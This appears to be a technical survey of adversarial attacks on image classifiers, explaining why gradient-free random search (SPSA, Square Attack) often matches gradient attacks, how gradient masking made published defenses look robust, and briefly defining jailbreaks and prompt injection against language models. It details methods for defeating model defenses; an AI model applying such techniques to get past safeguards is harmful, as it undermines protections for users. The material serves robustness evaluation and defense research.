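# Why simple search keeps defeating adversarial defenses and safety training

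## Attacks, defenses and what counts as simple search

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how someone can deliberately make a trained model fail, and of how to build models that resist such attacks. Much of it concerns image classifiers, which can mislabel a photograph after changes too small for a person to notice. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) gives the example of a network that recognizes a tiger cat but reports a bus after slight changes to the pixel values. An input altered like this, within a stated limit, is called an adversarial example. More recently, much of the field has moved to language models, where the failure is a harmful or hijacked answer instead of a wrong label.

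Many of the best-known attacks on image classifiers use gradients, which show how the model's error would respond to a small change in each pixel. The attacker then changes all the pixels slightly in the directions that increase the error. Other attackers make a random change, look at the model's output, and keep the change if it helped. This method ignores most of the information about the model, yet since 2017 it has repeatedly matched or beaten gradient-based attacks, first on images and later on text.

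### The attacker's problem

To a classifier, an image x is a list of numbers between 0 and 1. The classifier computes a score for each class and reports the class with the highest score. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, call a changed image x̂ an adversarial example for x if its top class is wrong, it is still a valid image, and

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε

where ε is the limit on the distance between the two. Researchers often measure distance by the largest change to any single pixel, and a typical limit is then 8/255, or about 3% of the range from black to white. Finding x̂ is a minimization problem. The quantity to minimize (the loss) is the margin: the score of the true class minus the best score among the other classes. Once the margin drops below zero, the label flips.

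The limit ε is one part of a threat model, which states what an attacker may change and see, and what resources they may use. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, insist on a threat model because a claim of robustness without one is either impossible or trivial to refute. If there is no limit on changes, for example, anybody can fool a classifier by painting over the whole picture.

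Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a given attack. The last four words matter. What a defender would like to know is the accuracy under the worst permitted change, but computing that is usually intractable, so evaluators run an attack and count the survivors. A better attack can only push the number down. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, reported 46% for their network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color images, against their strongest attacks, and 64% for the same network against attackers who could not read its weights. (Later researchers gave the name obscurity to the gap between a model's true worst-case error and the error that a given attack finds.)

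### What the attacker can see

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute any gradient. A black-box attacker with scores can only send inputs, each counted as one query, and read the score of every class or possible next word. An attacker with access only to the final output sees just a label or a piece of text.

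An attacker without the weights can also train a substitute model, use gradients to attack it, and try the result on the target, where it often works too. Researchers call this a transfer attack.

### Following the gradient

The gradient of a loss lists, for every input number, how fast the loss would rise if that number rose a little. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard gradient attack on image classifiers, repeats one update, which Mądry and colleagues write essentially like this:

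xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) ]

Here xₜ is the altered image after t steps, y is the true label and θ is the model's weights. L is the training loss. It is large when the model is wrong, so the attacker tries to increase it, which has much the same effect as reducing the margin. ∇ₓ L is the gradient with respect to the pixels, and "sign" keeps only whether each entry is positive or negative. α is the step size. Π is the projection, which takes any pixel that differs from its original value by more than ε and moves it back to that limit.

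Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, but allowed that there might be isolated inputs with much higher loss that gradient-based attacks would not find.

Gradients also take little computation. According to *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), a full gradient takes less than six times as much work as running the function once, and typically two to three times as much. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so an attacker who estimated the gradient by changing each number separately would need 150,529 queries for a single step.

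Even cleverer gradient-free methods need more queries than gradient-based ones, at least in theory. In *How to Look Inside the Black Box*, Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues (2026) report that for smooth convex problems (bowl-shaped ones, where any local minimum is also the global one), working without gradients multiplies the number of queries by a factor of n, where n is the count of input numbers. They cite a proof that no method can avoid this factor over a wide range of accuracies. In *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013) had found a matching result for noisy problems. Convergence there slows by a factor of about √n, and because the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of steps, reaching the same error takes about n times as many steps. A neural network's loss is not convex, so these results don't apply directly to attacks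 on one, but they explain why Carlini and colleagues could write in 2019 that gradient-free attacks "should almost always do worse" than gradient-based ones.

### Three kinds of simple search

In this report, simple search means any attack that proposes changes at random or by mutation and chooses among them using only the model's outputs.

Repeated sampling is the crudest kind of search. The attacker draws a random change, submits it, and checks whether it worked. If it fails, the attacker draws again without using anything from the failed try. When each try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so a 1% chance per try becomes 63% after a hundred tries. Very rare failures are still hard to find this way. Carlini and colleagues point out that a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure in a system that fails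 one time in a billion. Best-of-n selection is a closely related method in which someone draws n answers from a model and keeps the one that a reward function scores highest.

Random search goes back to a 1963 paper by L. A. Rastrigin. The attacker records the loss of a starting input, then repeatedly adds a random change, projects the result back inside the limit, and queries the model. If the loss fell, the changed input becomes the new starting point; otherwise the attacker discards the change. The feedback is a score, but the attacker uses it only to check whether each new input is better than the best so far.

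Random search can work even without the model's scores. Brendel and colleagues' Boundary Attack starts from an image of random noise that the model already misclassifies, then takes random steps towards the original photograph, keeping only those after which the label is still wrong. The attacker can measure the distance to the original without the model, so the only output it needs from the model is the label.

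In evolutionary search, the attacker keeps a population of candidates. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI*, describe the general cycle: score every candidate, pick parents among the better ones, produce offspring by mutating or recombining them, select the next generation from old and new together, and repeat. The scores are the feedback. The population provides variety, so two half-successful attacks can contribute different parts to a third.

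### A worked example with two numbers

Take an "image" of two numbers, (0.50, 0.50), and let each move by at most 0.10. Suppose the margin of the true class is 0.7 − 2a + b, where a and b are the two numbers. At the start it is 0.20, so the model is right. A run of random search might go like this:

| Try | Random change | Candidate | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (+0.04, +0.03) | (0.54, 0.53) | 0.15 | accept |
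| 2 | (−0.05, +0.02) | (0.49, 0.55) | 0.27 | reject |
| 3 | (+0.03, −0.05) | (0.57, 0.48) | 0.04 | accept |
| 4 | (+0.06, +0.01) | (0.60, 0.49) after projection from 0.63 | −0.01 | accept; label flips |

In the first try, the change to b raised the margin, but the attacker kept it because a and b changed together and the margin fell overall. PGD avoids this mistake by using the gradient, which shows that a should rise and b should fall. With a step size of 0.04, it moves to (0.54, 0.46) and then to (0.58, 0.42), where the margin is −0.04. Repeated sampling would take 16 tries on average, because the label flips in one sixteenth of the permitted square. Evolution can combine the candidates (0.54, 0.53) and (0.50, 0.44), which have margins of 0.15 and 0.14. Taking the first number from the first candidate and the second number from the other gives (0.54, 0.44), which has a margin of 0.06.

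Suppose a defender rounds both numbers to the nearest 0.05 before classifying. Tiny changes no longer have any effect, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD never leaves its starting point. The random changes are large enough to move from one rounded value to the next. The same four tries would give the same results and end on an exact tie between the classes, where one more change in the right direction would fool the classifier. This is called gradient masking, which means that the gradients vanish or mislead even though adversarial examples still exist.

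### Training as a defense

Rounding is a trick. Adversarial training is a more serious defense, in which the developer generates attacks during training and teaches the model to classify them correctly. Mądry and colleagues write it as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the inner part, the attacker looks for the change δ, within the allowed set S, that makes the loss largest. In the outer part, the developer chooses weights θ that keep this worst-case loss small on average (E) over the data. In practice, developers use PGD to approximate the inner maximum, so the quality of the defense depends on how close PGD comes to the true worst case.

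The equivalent attacks on language models are defined more loosely. In refusal training, a developer trains the model to decline harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input, usually written by the user, that gets the model to comply anyway. In a prompt injection, someone else targets the user by hiding instructions in a web page or email that the model reads while working for the user. The instructions might try to make the model leak files, for example.

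The mathematics used for attacks on images does not carry over to text. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Position* that jailbreaks have no natural ε, because a harmful answer is a failure whatever the input looked like. Researchers also lack a precise test for success. They usually ask another language model to judge, and many such judges count any answer that is not a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. Text is also discrete, so an attacker cannot move a word slightly in the direction of a gradient. Gradient attacks on text exist, the best known being Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) from 2023, but Rando and colleagues describe this sort of optimization as extremely inefficient and "close to random search".

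### When one attack rivals another

Attacks are usually measured by attack success rate, the share of targets or requests on which an attack succeeds within its budget. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons are between unlike quantities, such as the success of a single try and the best of many. For example, if every request has a 1% chance of succeeding on each independent try, a hundred tries raise the success rate from 1% to 63%. But if one request in a hundred always succeeds and the rest never do, the rate stays at 1% however many tries the attacker makes.

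Attacks rank differently by the number of queries they need than by the size of the changes they make. On three ImageNet networks, Brendel and colleagues found that the Boundary Attack, which sees only a model's labels, ended closer to the original photograph than Carlini and Wagner's strong gradient attack at its default settings, but not quite as close as DeepFool, another gradient attack. Carlini and colleagues agreed that the Boundary Attack's changes are often about as small as those of the strongest white-box attacks, though it needs far more queries to find them. The extra queries matter if a website's owner can cut off a visitor after a few hundred requests, but they matter less to a researcher who can let the search run overnight on her own machine.

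The amount of computation an attack needs is a separate matter, and gradient methods don't always need the least. Nasr and colleagues note that GCG takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 each) to optimize a string of 20 tokens (words or parts of words). People disagree about how much weight to give computation. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds it to the definition of an attacker's capability. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with ample computing power, arguing that a defense was never secure if it can be broken by a day of computing on a cluster of ordinary processors.

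Attacks also differ in how much human effort they require. An adaptive attack, one designed or tuned for the particular defense it faces, may need an expert to find out why the gradients fail and build a way around the problem. Random search can often be run unchanged, so it can easily take fewer hours of skilled labor even when it needs more queries.

A white-box attacker can always ignore the weights and run a random search, so with the same budget the best possible white-box attack is never worse than the best black-box one. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, therefore treat a black-box attack that beats a white-box attack as a sign that something has gone wrong with the gradients or with how the attacker used them. Some evaluators now check for this routinely. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*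 (2026) pairs gradient attacks with a randomized search to test whether a model's apparent robustness holds against an attacker who doesn't use gradients.

Broken gradients may explain why methods that ignore most of the available information do so well. The problems may also be easier than their size suggests. Gasnikov and colleagues raise this possibility for a related puzzle, the success of gradient-free methods at fine-tuning language models with around a billion parameters, where worst-case theory predicts a prohibitive slowdown. They hypothesize that only a few directions matter and that the slowdown depends on that smaller number. The success of simple search could also be overstated, because its users gave it more tries or because nobody tuned the gradient attack it beat.

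## Image defenses that hid their gradients

By the count of Athalye and colleagues, the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) had 13 papers on defenses against adversarial examples. Nine of them claimed robustness to white-box attackers without offering a mathematical proof. When Athalye and colleagues retested those nine, they found that seven relied on gradients that led attackers nowhere. Under better attacks, six of the seven fell completely and one fell partly. (One of the six was a detector of adversarial examples, whose authors had not put it forward as a defense.)

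The retest was fairly careful. It used each paper's threat model, so the defenders could not object that the test conditions had changed. In a talk on the work, Carlini (2018) said that the team first reproduced the original results with the original, weaker attacks, and showed its own results to the papers' authors.

Athalye and colleagues call the cause obfuscated gradients, meaning gradient masking that results from a defense's design. They describe three kinds.

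### Three ways to break a gradient

Shattered gradients come from operations that have no useful derivative. One of the papers proposed thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The gradient is zero almost everywhere, as with rounding. The designers built a gradient attack for such inputs and reported 50% accuracy against it on CIFAR-10 with pixel changes limited to about 8/255, or 80% with adversarial training.

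Another defense made its gradients stochastic by rescaling every image to a random size and then randomly padding it with zeros. An attacker who computes the gradient for one random draw learns little about the next. The strongest attack its designers ran left the model with 32.8% accuracy on ImageNet. They considered a stronger attack that would cover more of the random choices but dismissed it as "computationally impossible".

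Vanishing and exploding gradients come from very long computations. PixelDefend uses a generative model that estimates how probable an image is. Before classifying an image, it adjusts the pixels, within a limit, to make the image more probable and try to undo the attacker's changes. To differentiate through this process, an attacker has to multiply derivatives across a long chain of steps, and the product tends to become extremely small or extremely large. The PixelDefend paper claimed 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

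### Repairing the gradient

None of this made Athalye and colleagues give up on gradients. They repaired them.

For shattered gradients they introduced Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defense forwards, but when computing the gradient backwards, replaces the troublesome step with a smooth function that behaves similarly. Many defenses consist of a preprocessor g, such as JPEG compression, followed by an ordinary classifier f. Since g leaves the image looking much the same, the simplest replacement for it is a function that does nothing at all:

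∇ₓ f(g(x)) at x̂ ≈ ∇ₓ f(x) at g(x̂)

In words, the attacker preprocesses the image, takes the classifier's gradient at the result, and applies that gradient to the image from before preprocessing.

The earlier two-number image starts at (0.50, 0.50) and has a margin of 0.7 − 2a + b. The defender rounds each number to the nearest 0.05, which stops PGD from moving. With BPDA, the attacker skips the rounding in the backward pass, recovers the true gradient of (−2, 1), and takes the same two steps as PGD with no defense, to (0.58, 0.42). The defense rounds this to (0.60, 0.40), where the margin is −0.10, so the label flips.

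BPDA gradients are slightly wrong at each step, so the attack often needs more steps than PGD would. It still cut thermometer encoding's accuracy to 0%. When thermometer encoding was combined with adversarial training, BPDA cut accuracy from 80% to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves without the encoding. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to the weak attack that the designers had trained against. BPDA also cut accuracy to 9% against PixelDefend, which has a vanishing gradient rather than a missing one.

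For random defenses, the repair is expectation over transformation (EOT). The attacker computes the gradient for many random draws t and averages them, which works because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

∇ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ f(t(x))]

Athalye and colleagues' attack cut the accuracy of a model defended by random resizing and padding from 32.8% to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if it made the model misclassify the image ten times out of ten.

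Defense-GAN was the one defense that the attackers defeated only partly. It replaces each image of a handwritten digit with the nearest one that a generative network can produce. The attackers used a change of variables, searching over the generator's inputs so that every candidate was an image the generator could produce, which a perfect version of the defense would have left unchanged. They found an adversarial example for every image. But the real defense finds the nearest image imperfectly, and its errors altered the adversarial examples enough that they no longer fooled the classifier. The attackers then used BPDA, which lowered accuracy only to 55%. A later version of *The Robust Manifold Defense* (2017) presents an attack that fully defeats Defense-GAN.

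The two remaining papers used forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not weaken the claims of either. Mądry and colleagues' network still classified 47% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under attack.

Gradient attacks caused the best-known collapse of published defenses. This collapse belongs in the history of simple search because it showed how a standard gradient attack can fail against a model with many adversarial examples. In that situation, an attacker might do better without gradients.

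### Obscurity, and an attack without gradients

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, tried exactly that. They began by defining what a weak test misses:

L(θ) = E[ max over x′ within ε of x of ℓ(m_θ(x′), y) ]

L̂(θ, f) = E[ ℓ(m_θ(f(θ, x, y)), y) ]

Obscurity(θ, f) = L(θ) − L̂(θ, f)

Here m_θ is the model with weights θ, ℓ is the loss, and f is an attack, which returns one altered image for each original. If ℓ is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, L is the true worst-case error and L̂ is the error this attack causes. An attack cannot cause a higher loss than the worst case, so obscurity is never negative.

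Obscurity is as hard to compute as L itself, but a stronger attack gives a lower bound on it. If one attack leaves 75% accuracy and another leaves 10%, the model's obscurity to the weaker attack is at least 65 percentage points. Uesato and colleagues think obscurity is easier to reason about in advance than robustness. Researchers can consider whether a given attack would find adversarial examples if they existed, and PGD clearly would not on a model with no usable derivative.

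Their stronger attack was simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), a method from 1992 that estimates a gradient from the model's outputs. The quantity to reduce is the margin. One step goes like this:

1. Draw a random direction v, with an entry of +1 or −1 for every number in the image.
2. Run the model on x + δv and on x − δv, where δ is a small fixed distance, and record the margin each time.
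3. Subtract the margin at x − δv from the margin at x + δv, divide by 2δ, and multiply by v. This gives a crude estimate of the gradient.
4. Do the same for many random directions and average the estimates.
5. Move the image a little way against the average, project it back inside the limit ε, and start again.

In the example with two numbers and no rounding, the direction (+1, +1) gives the estimate (−1, −1), which has the wrong sign for b. The direction (+1, −1) gives (−3, 3). The average of the two estimates is (−2, 1), the true gradient. A real image has far too many numbers for the errors to cancel this neatly, so Uesato and colleagues used 8,192 directions per step. Each direction needs two evaluations, so each step took 16,384 runs of the model, although many of their attacks finished in under ten steps.

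SPSA can get past a masked gradient because it measures the change over a finite distance δ, whereas a true derivative describes an infinitely small change. If the defender rounds to the nearest 0.05, a δ of 0.01 still changes nothing at the starting point. A δ of 0.04 pushes both numbers over a rounding boundary, and the estimates from the same two directions then average to (−2.5, 1.25), which points the same way as the true gradient.

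SPSA is simple search only in a loose sense. It tries random changes and needs only the model's outputs, but it combines the results to estimate a gradient instead of keeping the best change.

### Where SPSA won and where it lost

Uesato and colleagues repeated the kind of test originally used on each defense, then tried an attack they expected to work better. Pixel values could change by up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on ImageNet.

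| Defense | Dataset | Accuracy, original kind of test | Accuracy, new attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 75% | about 10% | SPSA |
| JPEG compression | ImageNet | 15% | 0% | SPSA |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 36% | about 1% | Gradients averaged over the randomness |
| High-level guided denoiser | ImageNet | 75% | 0% | PGD through denoiser and classifier together |
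| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 47% | 51% | SPSA |

The PixelDefend result comes from a test on only 100 images, because the attack needed so much computation, and the test used a faster reimplementation of the defense. Still, the result agrees well with the 9% that Athalye and colleagues reached with BPDA. BPDA had also defeated JPEG compression, so a repaired gradient did about as well as SPSA against both defenses that SPSA beat. SPSA's advantage was that the attacker did not have to work out what was wrong with the gradient or design a substitute for it.

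Breaking two of the other defenses did not require a gradient-free attack. The high-level guided denoiser had won a defense competition at the 2017 NIPS conference, withstanding more than 100 attacks whose makers could not see it. Its designers' "white-box" test used only images made to fool the undefended classifier. But a denoiser is a neural network with usable gradients, and when Uesato and colleagues ran PGD through the whole system, its accuracy dropped to zero. An attack that is essentially EOT broke the random resizing defense, which had placed second in the same competition.

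They also used PGD to beat a detector built on the same kind of generative model as PixelDefend. The detector caught 99.7% of ordinary adversarial examples while wrongly flagging 1% of clean images. When the attacker added the detector's score to the loss, the detector caught none of the resulting adversarial examples.

SPSA was the weaker attack on the adversarially trained network in the last row of the table, leaving 51% accuracy where PGD left 47%. SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images, or two in a sample of 1,000. Based on the accuracy figures, PGD succeeded where SPSA failed on roughly 4%. The two attacks also reached similar margins on almost every image.

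With the same ε and dataset, the same attack lowered PixelDefend's measured accuracy under attack by 65 points but did not lower that of adversarial training. The natural explanation is that gradient-free attacks help when a model's gradients are bad. Otherwise they find slightly fewer adversarial examples than gradient attacks and need far more computation (orders of magnitude more, according to Uesato and colleagues). Square Attack, a true random search from 2019, has also beaten gradient attacks on models with masked gradients.

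Uesato and colleagues call their evidence on adversarial training "far from conclusive". One reason for caution is that SPSA follows an estimated slope, so it may get stuck in many of the same places as PGD. If an adversarially trained network has isolated adversarial examples that no slope leads to, both attacks could miss them.

### Five warning signs, and a defense that passed

An evaluator who runs only PGD may never notice that the gradients are masked. Athalye and colleagues list five symptoms to look for:

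- An attack that takes a single step does better than one that takes many. The longer attack has probably got stuck.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training had this symptom in its designers' own results: images made against a different model cut accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack left 80%.
- An attack with no limit on its changes succeeds less than 100% of the time. With no limit any classifier should fail, so the fault must lie in the attack. On Defense-GAN, an unlimited attack had fooled the most vulnerable model only 30% of the time.
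- Random sampling, with 100,000 or more tries around an image, finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack missed.
- Raising ε does not raise the success rate.

Athalye and colleagues warned that the list might not cover every case, but other researchers soon treated it as a test that a defense could pass. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) cites eight papers that used it this way and shows why the test doesn't work.

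Their counterexample is parametric noise injection, a defense that adds random noise inside the network, usually to its weights, and learns during adversarial training how much noise to add. It shows none of the five symptoms. Popovic and colleagues trained image classifiers with and without the noise, then attacked them with ordinary PGD and with PGD using EOT. These are their accuracies for one common form of the defense:

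| Network and limit | No noise, PGD | Noise, PGD | Noise, PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 2/255 | 65.4% | 70.3% | 62.7% |
| ResNet-50, 4/255 | 50.9% | 60.6% | 44.5% |
| DeiT-S, 4/255 | 27.2% | 31.1% | 25.9% |

Under plain PGD, the noise seems to improve robustness by up to ten points. When the attack uses averaged gradients, the noisy networks do worse than the same networks without noise. Adversarial training keeps their robustness from collapsing, but the noise only obscures their gradients.

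The noise probably passes the checklist because it blurs the gradient without destroying it. For instance, attacks with many steps still beat attacks with one. On the ResNet-50 at 4/255, accuracy was 71.2% under a one-step attack and 60.6% under PGD. Two of the five symptoms compare gradient attacks with attacks that don't use gradients, so a defense without those symptoms has held up about as well against simple search as against PGD. Running a black-box attack alongside PGD is a sensible precaution, but it can miss this kind of masking.

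Popovic and colleagues recommend adding EOT to the checklist, but concede that even this may not catch everything. Masking is hard to detect partly because it comes in degrees. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) criticizes existing tests for being mostly yes-or-no and proposes metrics for how much masking a network has.

### Masked gradients since 2018

Later defenses returned to PixelDefend's approach, using diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. A diffusion purifier adds noise to an incoming image and then removes it, ideally along with the attacker's changes. The process is long and random, and computing its exact gradient takes a lot of memory, so for years evaluators approximated it.

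Those approximations made the defenses look stronger than they were. One purifier, MimicDiffusion, had a reported accuracy of about 92% under attack on CIFAR-10. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) found that the test had left out the only path by which the input influences the output, because computing gradients along that path requires second derivatives, which standard software turns off by default. With correct gradients, accuracy fell to between 3% and 4% when a single error in 128 random purifications counted as a failure. Some of that drop comes from the stricter scoring, since accuracy was 26% to 28% under a majority vote over the purifications.

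BPDA's approximate gradients also turned out to be misleading, so a defense may survive BPDA only because the approximation is poor. In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) computed exact gradients by saving only the intermediate images and recomputing each step when needed, which roughly doubles the running time. On CIFAR-10, a diffusion purifier kept 86% accuracy under BPDA but 42% under exact gradients. An older type of purifier kept 50% and 6%, respectively. BPDA in its simplest form assumes that preprocessing barely changes the image, and in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) class it as ineffective against diffusion purifiers.

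Some gradient masking is accidental. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, traced the apparent robustness of Sabre, a defense accepted at a leading security conference, to a bug in its evaluation code. Fixing one line reduced its accuracy under attack to 0%. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports that, after training, classifiers that read marks on paper ballots had gradients of exactly zero because their confidence was so high that the computer's arithmetic ran out of precision.

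Researchers have also found ways to check for the problem that take little compute. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes replacing a defense's gradient with random noise. The attack did about as well as before, which suggests that the real gradient carried little information. *DRIFT* (2025) compared its defense's gradients with measured changes in the loss over very short distances and found that the two agreed closely. This is good evidence that the software computed the derivative correctly, but weaker evidence against masking, because a correct derivative can still point the wrong way for a change of realistic size.

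The attacks need checking as well. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, retested a defense that combines predictions from many noisy copies of an image. A standard suite of attacks left 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10. To compute gradients, they then replaced the defense's unusual voting rule with a plain average and averaged over the noise, which cut accuracy to 11%. These figures correct an earlier version of the report, in which a bug let the attack change pixels by up to ten times the permitted amount. Stanislav Fort, one of the defense's designers, found the bug.

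## Random squares against image classifiers

SPSA is one of several attacks that use queries to estimate a gradient the attacker can't read. An early one, *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), short for zeroth-order optimization, moved a pixel value slightly up and slightly down and recorded how the model's scores changed. Doing this for every pixel value of one image on Inception-v3, a standard ImageNet network, would take 536,406 evaluations, so ZOO updated a few values at a time, beginning with those most likely to matter. It succeeded about as often as Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack. Later attacks needed fewer queries. NES (2018) averages the effects of random changes to the whole image, much as SPSA does. Bandits (2019) also reuses estimates from earlier steps and relies on neighboring pixels having similar gradients.

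Other attacks used no gradient. The one-pixel attack chooses a pixel and a new color for it by differential evolution, an evolutionary search that builds new candidates from the differences between old ones. GenAttack uses a genetic algorithm and got past some defenses based on randomness or rounding. The Boundary Attack, described earlier, needs only labels. In SimBA (2019), the attacker draws a direction from a fixed set of mutually perpendicular ones, tries a small step along it and, if that fails, tries a step the other way. Because the directions are perpendicular and none is reused, later steps can't undo a poor one.

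Square Attack, which Andriushchenko and colleagues published in 2019, is closer to textbook random search than any of these.

### How Square Attack works

The loss is the margin, as in the earlier examples. The attack goes like this:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. Within each stripe, move each color channel (red, green and blue) up by ε or down by ε, choosing at random. Query the model and record the margin.
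2. Look up the current side length h in a fixed schedule, and pick a random position for a square of that size.
3. For each color channel, toss a coin and add either 2ε or −2ε to every pixel in the square. Project the result back inside the limit.
4. Query the model. If the margin fell, keep the new image. Otherwise go back to the previous one.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the label flips or the queries run out.

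Adding 2ε keeps each pixel value at one end of its permitted range, except where the original was almost black or white. Suppose a value was originally 0.40 and ε is 0.05, so the stripes have moved it to either 0.35 or 0.45. Adding 0.10 takes 0.35 to 0.45. It takes 0.45 to 0.55, which the projection brings back to 0.45. Two earlier attacks, Parsimonious and SignHunter, already relied on the fact that successful changes usually lie at these extremes. Searching only the extremes leaves two options for each value, and the attacker always uses nearly all of the permitted change. The earlier attacks divided the image along a fixed grid, whereas these squares can land anywhere.

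The side of the square, h, is the whole number closest to √(p·w²), where w is the width of the image in pixels and p is the share of the image to change in one step. Andriushchenko and colleagues start with p = 0.05 on ImageNet. A 224×224 image has 50,176 pixels, and 5% of that is about 2,509, so the first squares are 50 pixels on a side. With 10,000 queries available, p halves after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 steps, which shrinks the side to 35, 25, 18, 13, 9, 6, 4 and then 3 pixels. Shrinking the squares lets the attack make rough progress early and refine it later, much as gradient methods reduce their step size over time.

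The starting value of p is the only setting to tune, and it needs little tuning. Any value from 0.0125 to 0.4 kept the average on ResNet-50, another standard network, below 140 queries. This helps an attacker who has too few queries to search for good settings.

### The ImageNet test

The main test used 1,000 ImageNet images, a limit of 10,000 queries per image, and ε = 0.05. The table gives the average number of queries and, in brackets, the share of images on which the attack failed.

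| Attack | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 957 (3.4%) | 727 (1.4%) | 394 (2.0%) |
| Evolution strategy (DFO-CMA) | 630 (0.8%) | 270 (0.0%) | 219 (0.1%) |
| SignHunter | 471 (1.0%) | 129 (0.1%) | 95 (0.3%) |
| Square Attack | 197 (0.3%) | 73 (0.0%) | 31 (0.0%) |

The average query counts include only successful attacks, so an attack that fails on the hard images gets a lower average. Square Attack still has the lowest averages. Its median on ResNet-50 was 11 queries, so about half the attacks had ended by the time the squares first shrank. On VGG-16 the median was 1, so the initial stripes alone fooled the network on at least half of the images.

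The comparison seems fair to Bandits, because Andriushchenko and colleagues fixed a bug in its released code before running it. The bug had made Bandits look worse than it was, with an average of 1,117 queries on Inception-v3. Across ten runs with different random seeds, Square Attack averaged 72 queries on ResNet-50 with a standard deviation of 2, so luck doesn't explain the result.

An ε of 0.05 is nearly 13/255, and changes of that size are visible. At 4/255, which is too small to see, the attack still failed on only 0.3% of images against ResNet-50, but the average number of queries rose to 652. Against Inception-v3, it failed on 5.4% of images.

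Square Attack also has a version that limits the Euclidean distance (ℓ2), the square root of the sum of all the squared changes, instead of the usual largest single change (ℓ∞). All the pixels share the ℓ2 limit, so each step moves some of the change from one window of the image to another. When the attacker wanted a particular wrong label on Inception-v3, with 60,000 queries per image, this version failed on 33.5% of images, compared with 24.5% for Bandits and 25.5% for SimBA. When any wrong label would do, it failed less often than either.

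### How crude is it?

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested which parts of Square Attack's design mattered by replacing them one at a time in attacks on ResNet-50. Every version succeeded on every image.

| Area changed in each step | Signs within the area | Start | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | Random for each pixel | Stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered pixels | Random for each pixel | Random | 393 | 132 |
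| Scattered pixels | Same for each channel | Stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square | Random for each pixel | Stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Rectangle | Same for each channel | Stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | Same for each channel | Random | 91 | 26 |
| Square | Same for each channel | Stripes | 73 | 11 |

The second row is the crude attack, without stripes, squares or shared colors. It averaged 393 queries, compared with 727 for Bandits, which estimates gradients. Making random changes and keeping only those that helped was enough to fool an undefended network every time.

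They were not enough to beat SignHunter, the best search of the day, which needed only 129. The rest of the improvement came from choosing better changes to try. With the striped start in both cases, switching from scattered pixels to solid squares cut the average to less than a fifth. The stripes cut the average by about 20% and the median by more than half. The rule for accepting changes is therefore crude, but the choice of changes draws on a good deal of knowledge about how image classifiers work.

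Much of that knowledge concerns convolutional filters. A convolutional network begins by sliding small grids of weights across the image. At each position it multiplies the pixels under the grid by the weights and adds up the results. If a filter has weights wᵢⱼ and no pixel changes by more than ε, the filter's output at one position can change by at most

ε · Σ |wᵢⱼ|

where the sum covers only the weights that lie over changed pixels. The attacker doesn't know the weights, so the best plan is to cover as many whole filter positions as possible.

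Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that, for a given number of pixels, a shape as close as possible to a square contains the most positions where a filter fits entirely inside it. With 36 pixels and a 3-by-3 filter, a 6-by-6 square contains 4 × 4 = 16 such positions, a 4-by-9 rectangle 14, a 3-by-12 rectangle 10, and a 2-by-18 strip none. Pixels scattered across the image will rarely cover even one.

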